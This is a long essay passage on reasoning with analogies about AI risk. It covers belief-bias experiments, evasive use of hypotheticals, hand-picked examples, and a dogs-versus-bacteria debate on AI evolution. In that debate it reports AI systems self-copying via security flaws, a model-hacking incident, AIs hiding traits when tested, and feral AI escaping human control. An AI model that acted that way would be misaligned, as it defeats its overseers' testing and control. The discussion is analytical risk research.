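Thorin's claim that Bifur's refusal changes nothing is surprising, since a thousand refusals would plainly change a lot. That is a good reason to look for the assumption behind the claim, which is that the number of miners doesn't depend on the wage. Norton's helicopter story deserves the same scrutiny, because a motionless rotor holding up a helicopter strongly suggests that something has gone wrong.

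A surprising result shows that we must reject something, but it may not be the conclusion. Gwern quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who compares two equations. If *x*² = 2 has a solution that is a fraction *p*/*q*, then *p*² = 2*q*². The number of times 2 divides *p*² is even, and the number of times it divides 2*q*² is odd, so the same number would have to be both even and odd. If *x*² = −1 has a solution, that solution is neither positive, negative nor zero.

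Both results look absurd, but mathematicians reject the fraction and accept the other number, which they call *i*. A whole number that was both even and odd would make one half a whole number, which would contradict ordinary arithmetic. Accepting *i* only means giving up the rule that every number is positive, negative or zero. That rule held for the numbers people already had, but they had no good reason to think it held for all numbers.

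Looking for faults can mislead people if they look harder when they dislike the ending. Suppose a reader meets 100 stories with welcome endings and 100 with unwelcome ones, and half of each group are faulty. A careful search finds the fault in 80% of faulty stories, while a quick look finds it in 20%. If she searches carefully only when the ending is unwelcome, she rejects 40 unwelcome stories and 10 welcome ones. She keeps 90 welcome stories and 60 unwelcome ones, although each group had 50 sound stories. About 44% of the welcome stories she keeps are faulty, compared with 17% of the unwelcome ones.

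Every objection this reader made was correct, so the problem could be found only by checking the stories she did not object to.

Readers can still reasonably look harder for faults in an analogy when the evidence makes its ending improbable, because a fault is then more likely. But a surprisingly good ending deserves as much suspicion as an equally surprising bad one.

### Refusing a story's assumptions

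A reader who finds a faulty assumption may be told that she is dodging the question. The writer Scott Alexander described this kind of evasion in a 2009 post, "The Least Convenient Possible World". In his example, a doctor could kill a healthy traveller and use the organs to save ten patients. Someone objected on biological grounds, and Alexander asked what they would do if everybody's organs were compatible. LessWrong's *Hypotheticals* lists the post along with a later one, "Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical".

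LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world* recommends assuming that every detail favours the idea you are arguing against. If your objection disappears, it may have been a rationalisation. In one example, a doctor could save ten patients by taking a traveller's organs. One commenter suggested that the patients draw lots instead, so that the loser's organs could save the other nine. But in a still less convenient world, only the traveller's organs are compatible with the patients, and the commenter would have to say whether the doctor may use them.

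Whether rejecting an assumption is evasion depends on how someone is using the story. The traveller story tests the principle that it is right to kill one person to save more. Organ compatibility has nothing to do with that principle, so bringing it up avoids the question. But if someone presents a story as a description of the target, its assumptions are claims about the world, which the other side may reject. The Eye's defender claimed that real security services might stop a dangerous AI, so gjm was entitled to doubt that claim.

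Thorin uses Alexander's technique when he grants Bifur the Balrog, the least convenient thing he could grant. Miller's claim is about what people would do if the danger were real. A reader can address that claim by saying that the kings could sign a treaty, but answering that superintelligent AI is centuries away evades it.

People can also use one story in both ways without noticing. Suppose someone agrees that if building AI were certain to kill everyone, governments should ban it. They have accepted a principle, but not that AI is certain to kill everyone, and they can point this out later without being evasive. A sensible reply to such a story is to grant its assumptions, answer the question, and then ask how likely the assumptions are.

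Another of Alexander's commenters recommended asking what would have to change in a story for someone to give the opposite answer, because this helps show what their answer depends on.

### Reversing the ending

Readers can similarly ask whether they would change their minds about how well an allegory's set-up matches its target if the set-up stayed the same but the ending were reversed.

The allegory of the mithril miners is useful here because its rules allow two endings, one in which the Balrog wakes within ten years and one in which it doesn't. If a reader of the first version objects that AI companies are nothing like mining companies, she should make the same objection to the second. If she accepts the comparison in the second version, she was objecting to the ending of the first.

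Adding an Eye isn't a fair reversal, because it changes the set-up as well as the ending. To test gjm, we would have to keep the Eye and let the Balrog beat it. gjm's objection that we have no reason to expect anything like an Eye would still apply, so gjm would probably pass. The Eye's defender might pass too, since security services are real and powerful whether or not the Eye wins.

A reader who changes her mind about an analogy when its ending changes hasn't necessarily made a mistake. She may have separate evidence that one of the endings is improbable. If so, she should be able to say what it is, and her view should change no more than that evidence justifies. If the source is historical, and she imagines learning that the records were wrong and events went the other way, she should expect her view to change because the analogy would have lost a premise.

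The test's main weakness is that people remember what they said about the original ending and may repeat it to seem consistent. They may also fail to notice their own belief bias, since an argument looks better when its conclusion is believable. It is safer to give each version to a different group of readers and have them mark each part of the set-up as present, absent or unknown before they compare answers.

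## How a conclusion distorts judgement: the experiments

Psychologists usually measure belief bias with syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments about how three groups overlap. A syllogism is much simpler than an allegory, but its validity is not in dispute, so a psychologist can tell when a believable conclusion has led someone to the wrong answer.

### Cigarettes and police dogs

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic arguments along these lines:

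- No cigarettes are cheap.
- Some addictive things are cheap.
- So some addictive things aren't cigarettes.

This argument is valid, because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. Another version has the premises that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. The same conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because they could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. The conclusion is equally believable in both arguments. Two further versions, one valid and one invalid, had the conclusion that some cigarettes aren't addictive, which people find much harder to believe.

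Each student judged all four kinds of argument, with a different topic for each (one was about police dogs). Most students read the premises in a short passage that resembled a news article. They had to say whether the conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true. The table gives the percentage who said it did.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
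|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted a believable conclusion equally often whether or not it followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they noticed the logic but still rejected more than half of the valid arguments.

The second experiment tested whether the passages, or having to explain answers aloud, had caused this. One group saw only the premises and another didn't have to explain anything, and the results were much the same. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. Two thirds of them still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

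Some students thought aloud as they worked. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, those who talked only about the conclusion went along with their beliefs 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who began with the premises. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, the figures were 73% and 54%. So students who began with the premises answered better, but they still often accepted an invalid argument when they believed its conclusion. The students chose where to begin, however, and perhaps the better reasoners chose the premises.

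Students who wrongly rejected a valid argument mentioned irrelevant information in 63% of their explanations, compared with 26% for those who accepted it. Evans and colleagues think that some of these explanations were rationalisations. Someone who dislikes how the mithril story ends might likewise object that its characters differ from AI researchers in some irrelevant way, such as having beards.

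People can misjudge an argument even when they don't want its conclusion to be true. The students misjudged the arguments though they presumably didn't much care whether some addictive things aren't cigarettes. A reader who doesn't care how an allegory ends can make the same mistake. Wishes may add to the problem, and Evans and colleagues mention a 1979 study by Lord, Lepper and Ross that comes closer to testing their effect. People in that study took research at face value when it agreed with their views, but criticised its methods when it didn't.

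### Worse reasoning or a lower bar

Evans and colleagues found little sign of one possible explanation, that people check the logic only when they disagree with the conclusion. Such uneven checking would leave a reader with too many faulty stories that have welcome endings. But students who thought aloud ignored the premises in 43% of cases when the conclusion was believable and in 38% when it wasn't, a difference far too small to explain the results.

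Another explanation is that people reason equally well whether or not they believe a conclusion, but demand less from an argument when they do. Suppose a reader calls an argument valid if it feels stronger than some threshold. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, and the strengths of valid and invalid arguments follow two equally wide bell curves, centred one standard deviation apart. With a threshold halfway between the centres, the reader accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones. If she lowers the threshold by one and a half standard deviations for believable conclusions, she accepts 98% of the valid ones and 84% of the invalid ones. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 14, which looks like worse reasoning, but she is as good as before at sensing which arguments are stronger.

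Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief affects only the threshold, and that psychologists had been using the wrong statistics for decades. *The neural correlates of belief bias* summarises their case. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes also favoured the threshold explanation in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019).

The 1983 figures don't fit this theory very well. In the second experiment, they imply that valid and invalid arguments were about 1.4 standard deviations apart when the conclusions were unbelievable, but only about 0.7 apart when they were believable. These estimates are rough because they treat 64 people as if they were one. But in the pooled data from 22 later studies, with 993 participants, people were about equally good at telling valid from invalid arguments whether or not they believed the conclusions.

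That average may hide differences between people. In one of those studies, 182 participants answered three trick questions, such as how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. (It takes them 100 days, not 5.) Those who got at least one question right were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions were unbelievable than when they were believable. The rest were poor at it in both cases.

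Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people two arguments at once and asked which was valid. This removed the effect of the threshold, because a general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help someone choose between two arguments. In the first two experiments, belief made no difference to accuracy. When people could see only one set of premises at a time, however, they did better with unbelievable conclusions. So belief probably affects reasoning in some people and some conditions, but a lower threshold seems to explain most of the bias.

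On either theory, a reader accepts too many bad arguments with believable conclusions, but the remedy differs. If a believable conclusion lowers her threshold for accepting an argument, she may already sense that a story is weak, and should ask whether she would accept an argument this weak for a conclusion she doubted. If it makes her reasoning worse, she has to work through the story again.

### Seeing the premises first

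If conclusions distort people's judgement of arguments, it seems sensible to show them the premises first. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999) tried this in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* with 80 undergraduates, who each judged eight syllogisms on a computer. Half saw the premises before the conclusion, and half saw the conclusion first.

| | Premises first | Conclusion first |
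|---|---|---|
| Accepted valid arguments | 79% | 54% |
| Accepted invalid arguments | 56% | 43% |
| Accepted believable conclusions | 83% | 61% |
| Accepted unbelievable conclusions | 52% | 36% |

Students who got the premises first paid more attention to logic: the gap between valid and invalid arguments was 23 points for them and 11 for the others. But they were no less swayed by belief. The gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions was 31 points for them and 25 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. For some students, the computer also waited three seconds before showing the second part, but this didn't help either.

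This result gives some reason to doubt that putting an allegory's ending last would prevent belief bias, but the students had all seen the conclusion before they answered, because nobody can say whether a conclusion follows without knowing what it is. A reader of an allegory can decide whether AI companies are like Thorin's mining company, and write her answer down, before she finds out whether the Balrog wakes. The ending can't influence that answer unless she guesses the ending in advance or changes her answer afterwards. Lambell and colleagues didn't test this, so the case for putting the ending last rests on this argument, not on their data.

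Asking two questions instead of one should also help. A student who thought it absurd that some cigarettes aren't addictive could only say whether the conclusion followed. If she could also have said that she didn't believe it, she might have found it easier to admit that it followed. The order of the questions matters, though, because one answer may affect the other. Evans and colleagues criticised earlier experimenters on these grounds for asking the same people about both validity and believability in one session, and had separate groups rate the conclusions. A reader who has to answer both questions herself should therefore judge the match first.

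### Analogies that people don't notice using

Syllogisms show what happens when people set out to judge an argument. An analogy can also influence people who aren't trying to judge anything.

In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. One version contained trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and another contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. Students who read the first version recommended a more forceful response, although the way refugees travel has no bearing on whether to intervene. Nobody had argued that the crisis was like 1938, so the students had no argument to check.

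This is a reason to be careful with surface details in AI stories. A writer who gives a fictional AI a red glowing eye doesn't explain how it works, but may remind readers of a film in which a computer kills the crew.

People can also remember an analogy's conclusion as something they read. In *Representational change and analogy*, Blanchette and Dunbar (2002) gave people a description of a target, and some also read about an analogous source. In a later memory test, those who had read about the source wrongly recognised sentences as ones they had read, when they could only have inferred them from the analogy. This happened even when the source and target had little in common on the surface. Day and Gentner (2007) found that people used an earlier example to understand a later one with a similar structure, but said they weren't aware of doing so.

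*Resistance is Futile* (Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen, 2005) tested whether disliking an analogy's implications changes how people remember it. People who read an analogy between gay people and left-handers were more likely to misremember its implications as statements they had seen, and their attitudes towards gay people made no difference to this.

Gentner describes evaluation as a separate step, in which people check, among other things, that an analogy's inferences don't contradict what they already know about the target. These memory experiments suggest that a reader can mix an inference from the analogy with what she knows about the target, and may then check the analogy against its own inferences. Suppose she reads Miller's story and then a news report about an AI company. A month later she may "remember" from the report that the company refused to slow down, and count this as evidence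 that the story fits. She can avoid this by rereading the report.

Perrott and colleagues also found that people with more positive attitudes towards gay people thought the analogy was sounder. Of all these results, this is the closest to the Eye's defender's accusation that gjm judged an analogy by whether its ending was welcome. But the participants already held these attitudes, and probably also differed in their beliefs about gay people. Someone who already believes that being gay is as harmless as being left-handed has a reason to find the analogy sound, whatever they hope. Separating liking from belief would require keeping the set-up the same and changing only how welcome the ending was, as in the test of reversing an allegory's ending, and none of these experiments did that.

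### Crime as a beast, and AI that "thinks"

A metaphor can be much shorter than an allegory and still suggest a conclusion. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city, but the facts were the same. Those who read about a beast were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to propose tougher policing, while the others were more likely to propose social reforms.

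When Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, they found no difference between the two metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the next year that public opinion on crime had shifted, and that the metaphors still had an effect once they updated their materials to allow for this. They may be right, but an effect that appears only with some answer options is probably not large.

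The words people use about AI may have a similar effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that describing AI systems in human terms influences how people understand those systems and which roles people let them have in society. This is plausible, but few researchers had tested it with a controlled experiment.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. The 815 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. For 718 of them, the articles were neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, edited to describe the systems in more or less human terms. For example, some participants read that nobody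 fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on thirteen measures, including whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and who is responsible when it causes harm. The evidence favoured no effect on twelve of them and was inconclusive on the last, which concerned whether AI will match human teachers.

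The other 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. So a single reading can change people's minds, and the articles' claims seem to have mattered more than whether they used words like "think". But even these articles didn't clearly change views about losing control of AI.

This doesn't show that AI allegories are harmless. A story about a Balrog gives readers a whole chain of events, far more than the word "think" gives them. One of the alarming articles compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but it also contained direct warnings, so nobody can tell how much the comparison contributed. Hou and colleagues also point out that language could have a larger effect over time. Their participants read for less than an hour, while some people on LessWrong have been reading stories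 about dangerous AI for years.

### Whether a particular reader is biased

The experiments on belief bias don't justify diagnosing it in an opponent, because people who reject an unbelievable conclusion are often right to do so.

In the second of the 1983 experiments, half of the arguments were valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, students rejected 87% of the invalid arguments and 38% of the valid ones, so about 70% of the arguments they rejected were invalid (87 out of every 125). If we knew only that a student had rejected an argument with an unbelievable conclusion, we should guess that the student was right. That figure depends on the share of arguments that are valid, and nobody knows what proportion of AI allegories are sound.

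One mistake doesn't reveal much about a person either. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, in slightly different forms. Of the 16 students who accepted the first form, 9 also accepted the second, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. So students who went along with their beliefs on the first form were hardly more likely than the others to do so on the second.

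So even if gjm had once rejected a good argument because of its conclusion, that would be little reason to think gjm had done so again with the Eye.

The same figures suggest that readers should worry more about the arguments they accept. When the conclusion was believable, students in the second experiment accepted 86% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, so only about 57% of the arguments they accepted were valid, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

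## Choosing between rival analogies

An analogy can have an accurate set-up and still mislead, because someone may have chosen the comparison for its outcome. Barnett raised this worry by asking why Cotra had compared AI to a chimpanzee and not to a golden retriever.

Cotra may not have selected the comparison herself, since she was repeating it from a podcast. But people may be more likely to remember and pass on frightening comparisons. If so, an honest speaker can repeat an example that other people have already filtered for being frightening.

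### What a hand-picked example is worth

A listener might consider two theories equally likely. On the first, 80% of animals that resemble AI in the relevant ways are dangerous as adults, and on the second only 20% are. If a speaker picks one of these animals at random and it is dangerous, the listener's confidence in the first theory should rise from 50% to 80%. But the speaker might look through ten of them for a dangerous one. This search is almost certain to succeed if the first theory is true, and has an 89% chance even if the second is. Finding a dangerous animal this way should therefore raise the listener's confidence only to about 53%.

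The chosen animal resembles AI equally well however the speaker found it, so checking the set-up wouldn't reveal the problem. The listener would need to know how the speaker chose the example, and often the speaker doesn't know either.

One reply to Barnett accepted that analogies are weak evidence and proposed rules for using them. People may offer analogies, but should give more weight to explicit models and to statistics from similar cases. They may also answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, as long as both sides soon move on to asking which is closer to the real case, and preferably to building a model. The commenter also warned against "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a different set of supposedly similar cases. If the other side can easily find a rival set, the original set was little better than an analogy.

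Barnett expects AI systems to fit into society because companies already train them to be kind and helpful, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Another commenter objected that without an explicit model, this is just reasoning by analogy with extra steps. The objection is partly right, since Barnett assumes that future systems will resemble present ones. But today's AI is a much closer analogue to future AI than any animal is.

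The chimpanzee and the retriever are more useful as analogies if we ask why they end differently. We can list sources that fit the target about equally well but have opposite endings, find the feature that explains the difference, and check whether the target has that feature.

Chimpanzees and retrievers differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters, so it helps to consider wolves too. Wolves and dogs are close relatives, but people have bred dogs for thousands of years, while wolves and chimpanzees have always chosen their own mates. This suggests that the endings depend on whether people chose which animals had offspring. We can then answer Barnett's question without considering which ending anyone prefers. The retriever is the better comparison if people have been selecting AI systems for gentleness, and the chimpanzee is better if they haven't.

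### Chameleons on the bookshelf

An author who invents a source can also choose its assumptions, which makes it even easier to reach a particular ending. Economists have the same problem because their models describe imaginary banks and consumers. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) gives that name to models whose assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but whose conclusions people still apply to the economy.

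*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes Pfleiderer's account of how a theoretical result can influence a policy debate before anyone has checked whether it applies to the real economy. An economist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Pfleiderer calls the result a bookshelf model. Other people then write "Q shows that X" and leave out the assumptions. When a sceptic challenges the assumptions, X's supporters answer that all models have unrealistic ones. They may add that everyone should take X seriously until the data refute it. Pfleiderer uses the term "theoretical cherry picking" for choosing assumptions because they lead to a desired result.

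Thorin's advice rests on a hidden assumption that wages don't affect the number of miners, so it could easily become a chameleon. Suppose an AI researcher uses the argument to justify taking a job, and a friend objects to that assumption. If the researcher answers that the story is only an allegory, they can't use it to justify taking the job either.

*Chameleon models in economics*, a reply to Pfleiderer, recommends testing such models rigorously instead of rejecting them in advance for implausible assumptions. This is good advice when there are data, because a model with odd assumptions may still predict well. But nobody can yet test a model of superintelligence against a superintelligence, so often we can check only the assumptions.

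Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, defend the use of models whose assumptions are known to be false. They treat such a model as a "theoretical case" rather than a general rule that data could refute. An economist compares it with a real problem, as she might compare a historical episode or an experiment. They give models, data and experiments equal standing as sources of knowledge. They also use arguments about complexity to explain why reasoning from cases is sometimes the best method and why economists prefer simple cases.

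This account explains well how a story about dwarves can teach people something. It doesn't solve Pfleiderer's problem, because an economist who wants X to happen can still write a model in which it does. Theoretical and real cases may be equally good at suggesting what to look for, but real cases are better evidence, just as recorded endings are better evidence than invented ones.

### Obedient dogs and resistant bacteria

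Researchers are already arguing about the feature that separates the retriever from the wolf, though their debate concerns selection among AI systems, not the comparison between training one system and human evolution. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some leave more copies than others, and that the copies inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks thinks AI systems in a competitive market will meet all three conditions.

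Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets the three conditions. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and when a dog attacks people, they often kill it or keep it from breeding. So the three conditions don't by themselves lead to selfishness. Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

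Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, while AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. But a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Safety therefore also depends on what the people in control select for.

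Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the standards for success and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without such control. They think AI development may soon lead to the second kind, where bacteria would be a better comparison than dogs.

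The bacteria illustrate a general rule, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains. Imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help organisms escape that control. Suppose each round of an antibiotic kills 99% of ordinary bacteria but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply. If one bacterium in a million is resistant at first, about 11% are resistant after three rounds and 86% after four.

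This happens because the surviving bacteria multiply on their own. If only the company can copy a model, a disobedient one that passes its tests can't spread by itself. But the company might unknowingly build its next model from that one, so, like a breeder, it also needs to be able to recognise the trait it is trying to remove.

Müller and colleagues doubt that AI companies can do this reliably. They argue that testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. For example, if a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing genetics. But a dog can't work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI might do so, but object that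 an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the hiding doesn't explain how selection made it selfish. Their objection works against Hendrycks's argument but, as they acknowledge, an AI could still have become selfish in some other way.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect control, whereas AI companies select for intelligence, which could help a system escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Neither comparison is very convincing. Breeders selected dogs for obedience, which affects control. A chess computer can only choose chess moves, so its record doesn't show what a system that plans equally well would do with access to the internet.

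They also disagree about open models. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval breeders also worked without a central plan, and that their different aims took dogs in many directions. But the more breeders there are, the more likely it is that one of them wants something dangerous. Boudry accepts that some will, and blames the resulting harm on human intentions rather than blind evolution. Lawmakers should care about this difference, even if victims may not, because breeders, unlike bacteria, may be deterred by the threat of prison.

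In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest checking which comparison fits a particular system by asking, "Can this system become a lineage?", and looking for five properties. Much of the evidence comes from the other papers in the exchange.

| What Rana and Singh would look for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| It can copy itself | Models have done this in experiments, some by exploiting security flaws |
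| Changes to it persist and pass to later versions | Some agents keep the prompts, skills and memories that they have revised |
| It has ways to vary | A research system called the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own agents' code |
| Something selects among the variants | In the Darwin Gödel Machine, scores on coding tests that people chose |
| It can act on the outside world | Agents can use browsers and cloud computers |

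Each of the five properties exists in some system, but nobody in the exchange identifies a system that has all five and reproduces outside human control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying in experiments isn't yet a result of evolution, though it could allow evolution to begin. Readers of Boudry's essay brought up the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. That incident shows that a company can lose control of what its models do, but OpenAI still decided which models to train next. The break-in would have been much stronger evidence for the comparison with bacteria if copies had kept running and multiplying where OpenAI couldn't delete them.

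For now, then, AI systems are closer to dogs. But Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, meaning it will start reproducing without human control. Boudry therefore supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as Müller and colleagues do. Boudry and Müller's group still disagree about how soon AI could go feral and how bad that would be.

In discussing how bad feral AI would be, Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But Boudry also mentions that human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction. One relevant difference is that a parasite usually needs its hosts, while the hunters could eat something else. A feral AI would currently be like a parasite, because it would need people to run power stations and make chips. If machines learned to do all that work, it would be more like the hunters. Boudry's own explanation is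 that the hunters were far more intelligent than their prey, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with well-behaved ones. That competition would help us only if the well-behaved AIs were about as capable and stayed on our side.

### When several analogies count as one

Hearing many alarming analogies can make a case seem stronger than it is, because the analogies may share an assumption. Barnett's list includes Stuart Russell's superior alien species and Ezra Klein's coders who summon something unknown through a portal. Both of these, like Cotra's chimpanzee, assume that an AI's character comes mostly from something other than its makers' choices, so all three fail if that assumption is false.

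Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, and she treats each of three analogies as evidence that is twice as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. If the analogies are independent, together they multiply the odds by eight, and her estimate should rise to 89%. If they all rely on the same assumption, they multiply the odds by only two, and her estimate should rise to 67%. Adding analogies about an octopus and a dragon that rely on that assumption shouldn't raise it any further.

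Reassuring analogies can overlap in the same way. The analogies with retrievers, poodles and chess computers all depend on people staying in charge of selection. A reader can test such a collection by supposing that the shared assumption is false and checking which analogies still work. Cotra's comparison of AI with a corporation would still work if the first assumption were false, because people create and staff a corporation, but it can still pursue something that none of them quite wants.

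Analogies that share an assumption can still add evidence about what follows from it. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics, and insects to pesticides. Together, these cases make it more credible that imperfect control leads to resistance in things that reproduce by themselves. But we couldn't learn from even a hundred such cases whether AI systems will reproduce by themselves.

### Which law an analogy suggests

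The choice of analogy matters in politics because different analogies suggest different laws. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, with some of the policies each suggests. If AI is seen as a product, it seems to belong under product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development. If governments see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, they will worry about rival states and proliferation. If they see it as the new electricity, they will think more about industry and who gets the benefits.

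Courts also have to choose between analogies. People suing the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called these programs collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they trained on. Critics of that comparison prefer to liken the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The collage analogy suggests infringement, while the inspector analogy suggests that copyright law either doesn't cover training or permits it. The analogies differ on whether the program contains copies of the pictures, which engineers can investigate.

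Maas thinks that in some sense an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of a loose label such as "black box", but the collage comparison includes a factual claim about storage, which can be wrong. Maas's warning that choosing one analogy hides the others is more useful. A legislator who hears AI compared only to products may never consider regulating it like a weapon.

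*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works cover the early development of the technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. They regularly note important differences: software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger of AI.

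Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the nuclear analogy don't require a close match. Nuclear history provides examples of radical plans that governments once took seriously, warnings from failed policies, and concepts such as deterrence. Hatz is right about the radical plans and the concepts, but warnings require a closer match, because one policy's failure is a reason to expect another to fail only if the cause of the failure is still present.

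After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control over all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but the later Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons was relatively successful. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance. The treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. Anyone proposing an international body for AI should therefore check whether it would lock in one country's lead, and whether the leading powers think they would gain from shared limits.

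Hatz's sample can't show how often the nuclear analogy helps. She included only works that made recommendations for AI, so a scholar who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful in it would probably not be among the 43.

### Saying that AI is different

People can also avoid comparing sources by dismissing every unwelcome precedent on the grounds that AI is different. If someone mentions that engineers made flying safer by learning from crashes, or that electricity took a long time to transform factories, they answer that superintelligence is different. Critics complain that no evidence could ever refute this reply, because it is about a future system that nobody has observed, and its defenders can imagine that system to be as powerful as their argument requires.

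The reply can be good if it is specific. Televisions and telephones never automated all mental work, but this isn't much reason to think that AI won't, because AI does mental work and they don't. Cotra rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps for a similarly specific reason. Programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, but developers don't produce modern AI systems that way. Barnett agreed with her, and asked only that people examine the chimpanzee analogy just as strictly.

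Anyone who says that AI is different should name the difference, explain which part of the precedent it undermines, and say what they would expect to observe if they were wrong. They should also apply the same difference to the precedents they like. Someone who thinks superintelligence is too unlike an aeroplane for aviation's safety record to count should probably also disregard cases of chimpanzees mauling people. Likewise, an optimist who dismisses the example of resistant bacteria because software isn't alive should stop citing obedient dogs.

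## How much an analogy can support a claim that cannot yet be tested

Schaumann could test whether meperidine relieved pain by giving it to animals, but nobody can test a claim about superintelligent AI this way, because no such AI exists. An analogy about it may fit well and do better than rival analogies, yet go untested for years. Governments and companies have to make decisions in the meantime, so they need to know how much to rely on the analogy alone.

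### Old facts side by side

In the Bayesian account of evidence, a fact supports a claim if learning the fact makes the claim more probable. If H is the claim, E is the fact and K is everything a person already knows, then E supports H when:

*P*(H given E and K) > *P*(H given K)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why analogies have trouble meeting this condition. Suppose a reader already knows that well-treated chimpanzees have attacked people and that companies train AI models to be friendly. Cotra's comparison connects these facts but doesn't add a new one. The evidence E is already part of the reader's background knowledge K, so the claim is equally probable with or without E. A reader who had never heard of the attacks would learn something, but mostly about chimpanzees rather than AI.

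Perhaps people could have a separate rule for raising their confidence when they hear a good analogy. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that any rule for raising confidence without new evidence leads to bets that are certain to lose. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20%, and her rule is to add ten percentage points whenever she hears a good analogy. She knows she will hear one at a lecture tomorrow. Today she thinks $20 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens, so she is willing to sell one. Tomorrow she will think $30 is fair, and will be willing to buy it back. She then loses $10 whether or not there is a disaster. (Collecting on the ticket would be a separate problem.)

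People don't keep everything they know in mind, so an analogy can make them notice a fact they had neglected. Archaeologists do something like this when they reinterpret old finds. Some Bayesians therefore let people revise their starting probabilities without following any rule. This seems realistic, but with no guidance on how far to revise them, a careful reader and a gullible one can both claim to have revised them properly.

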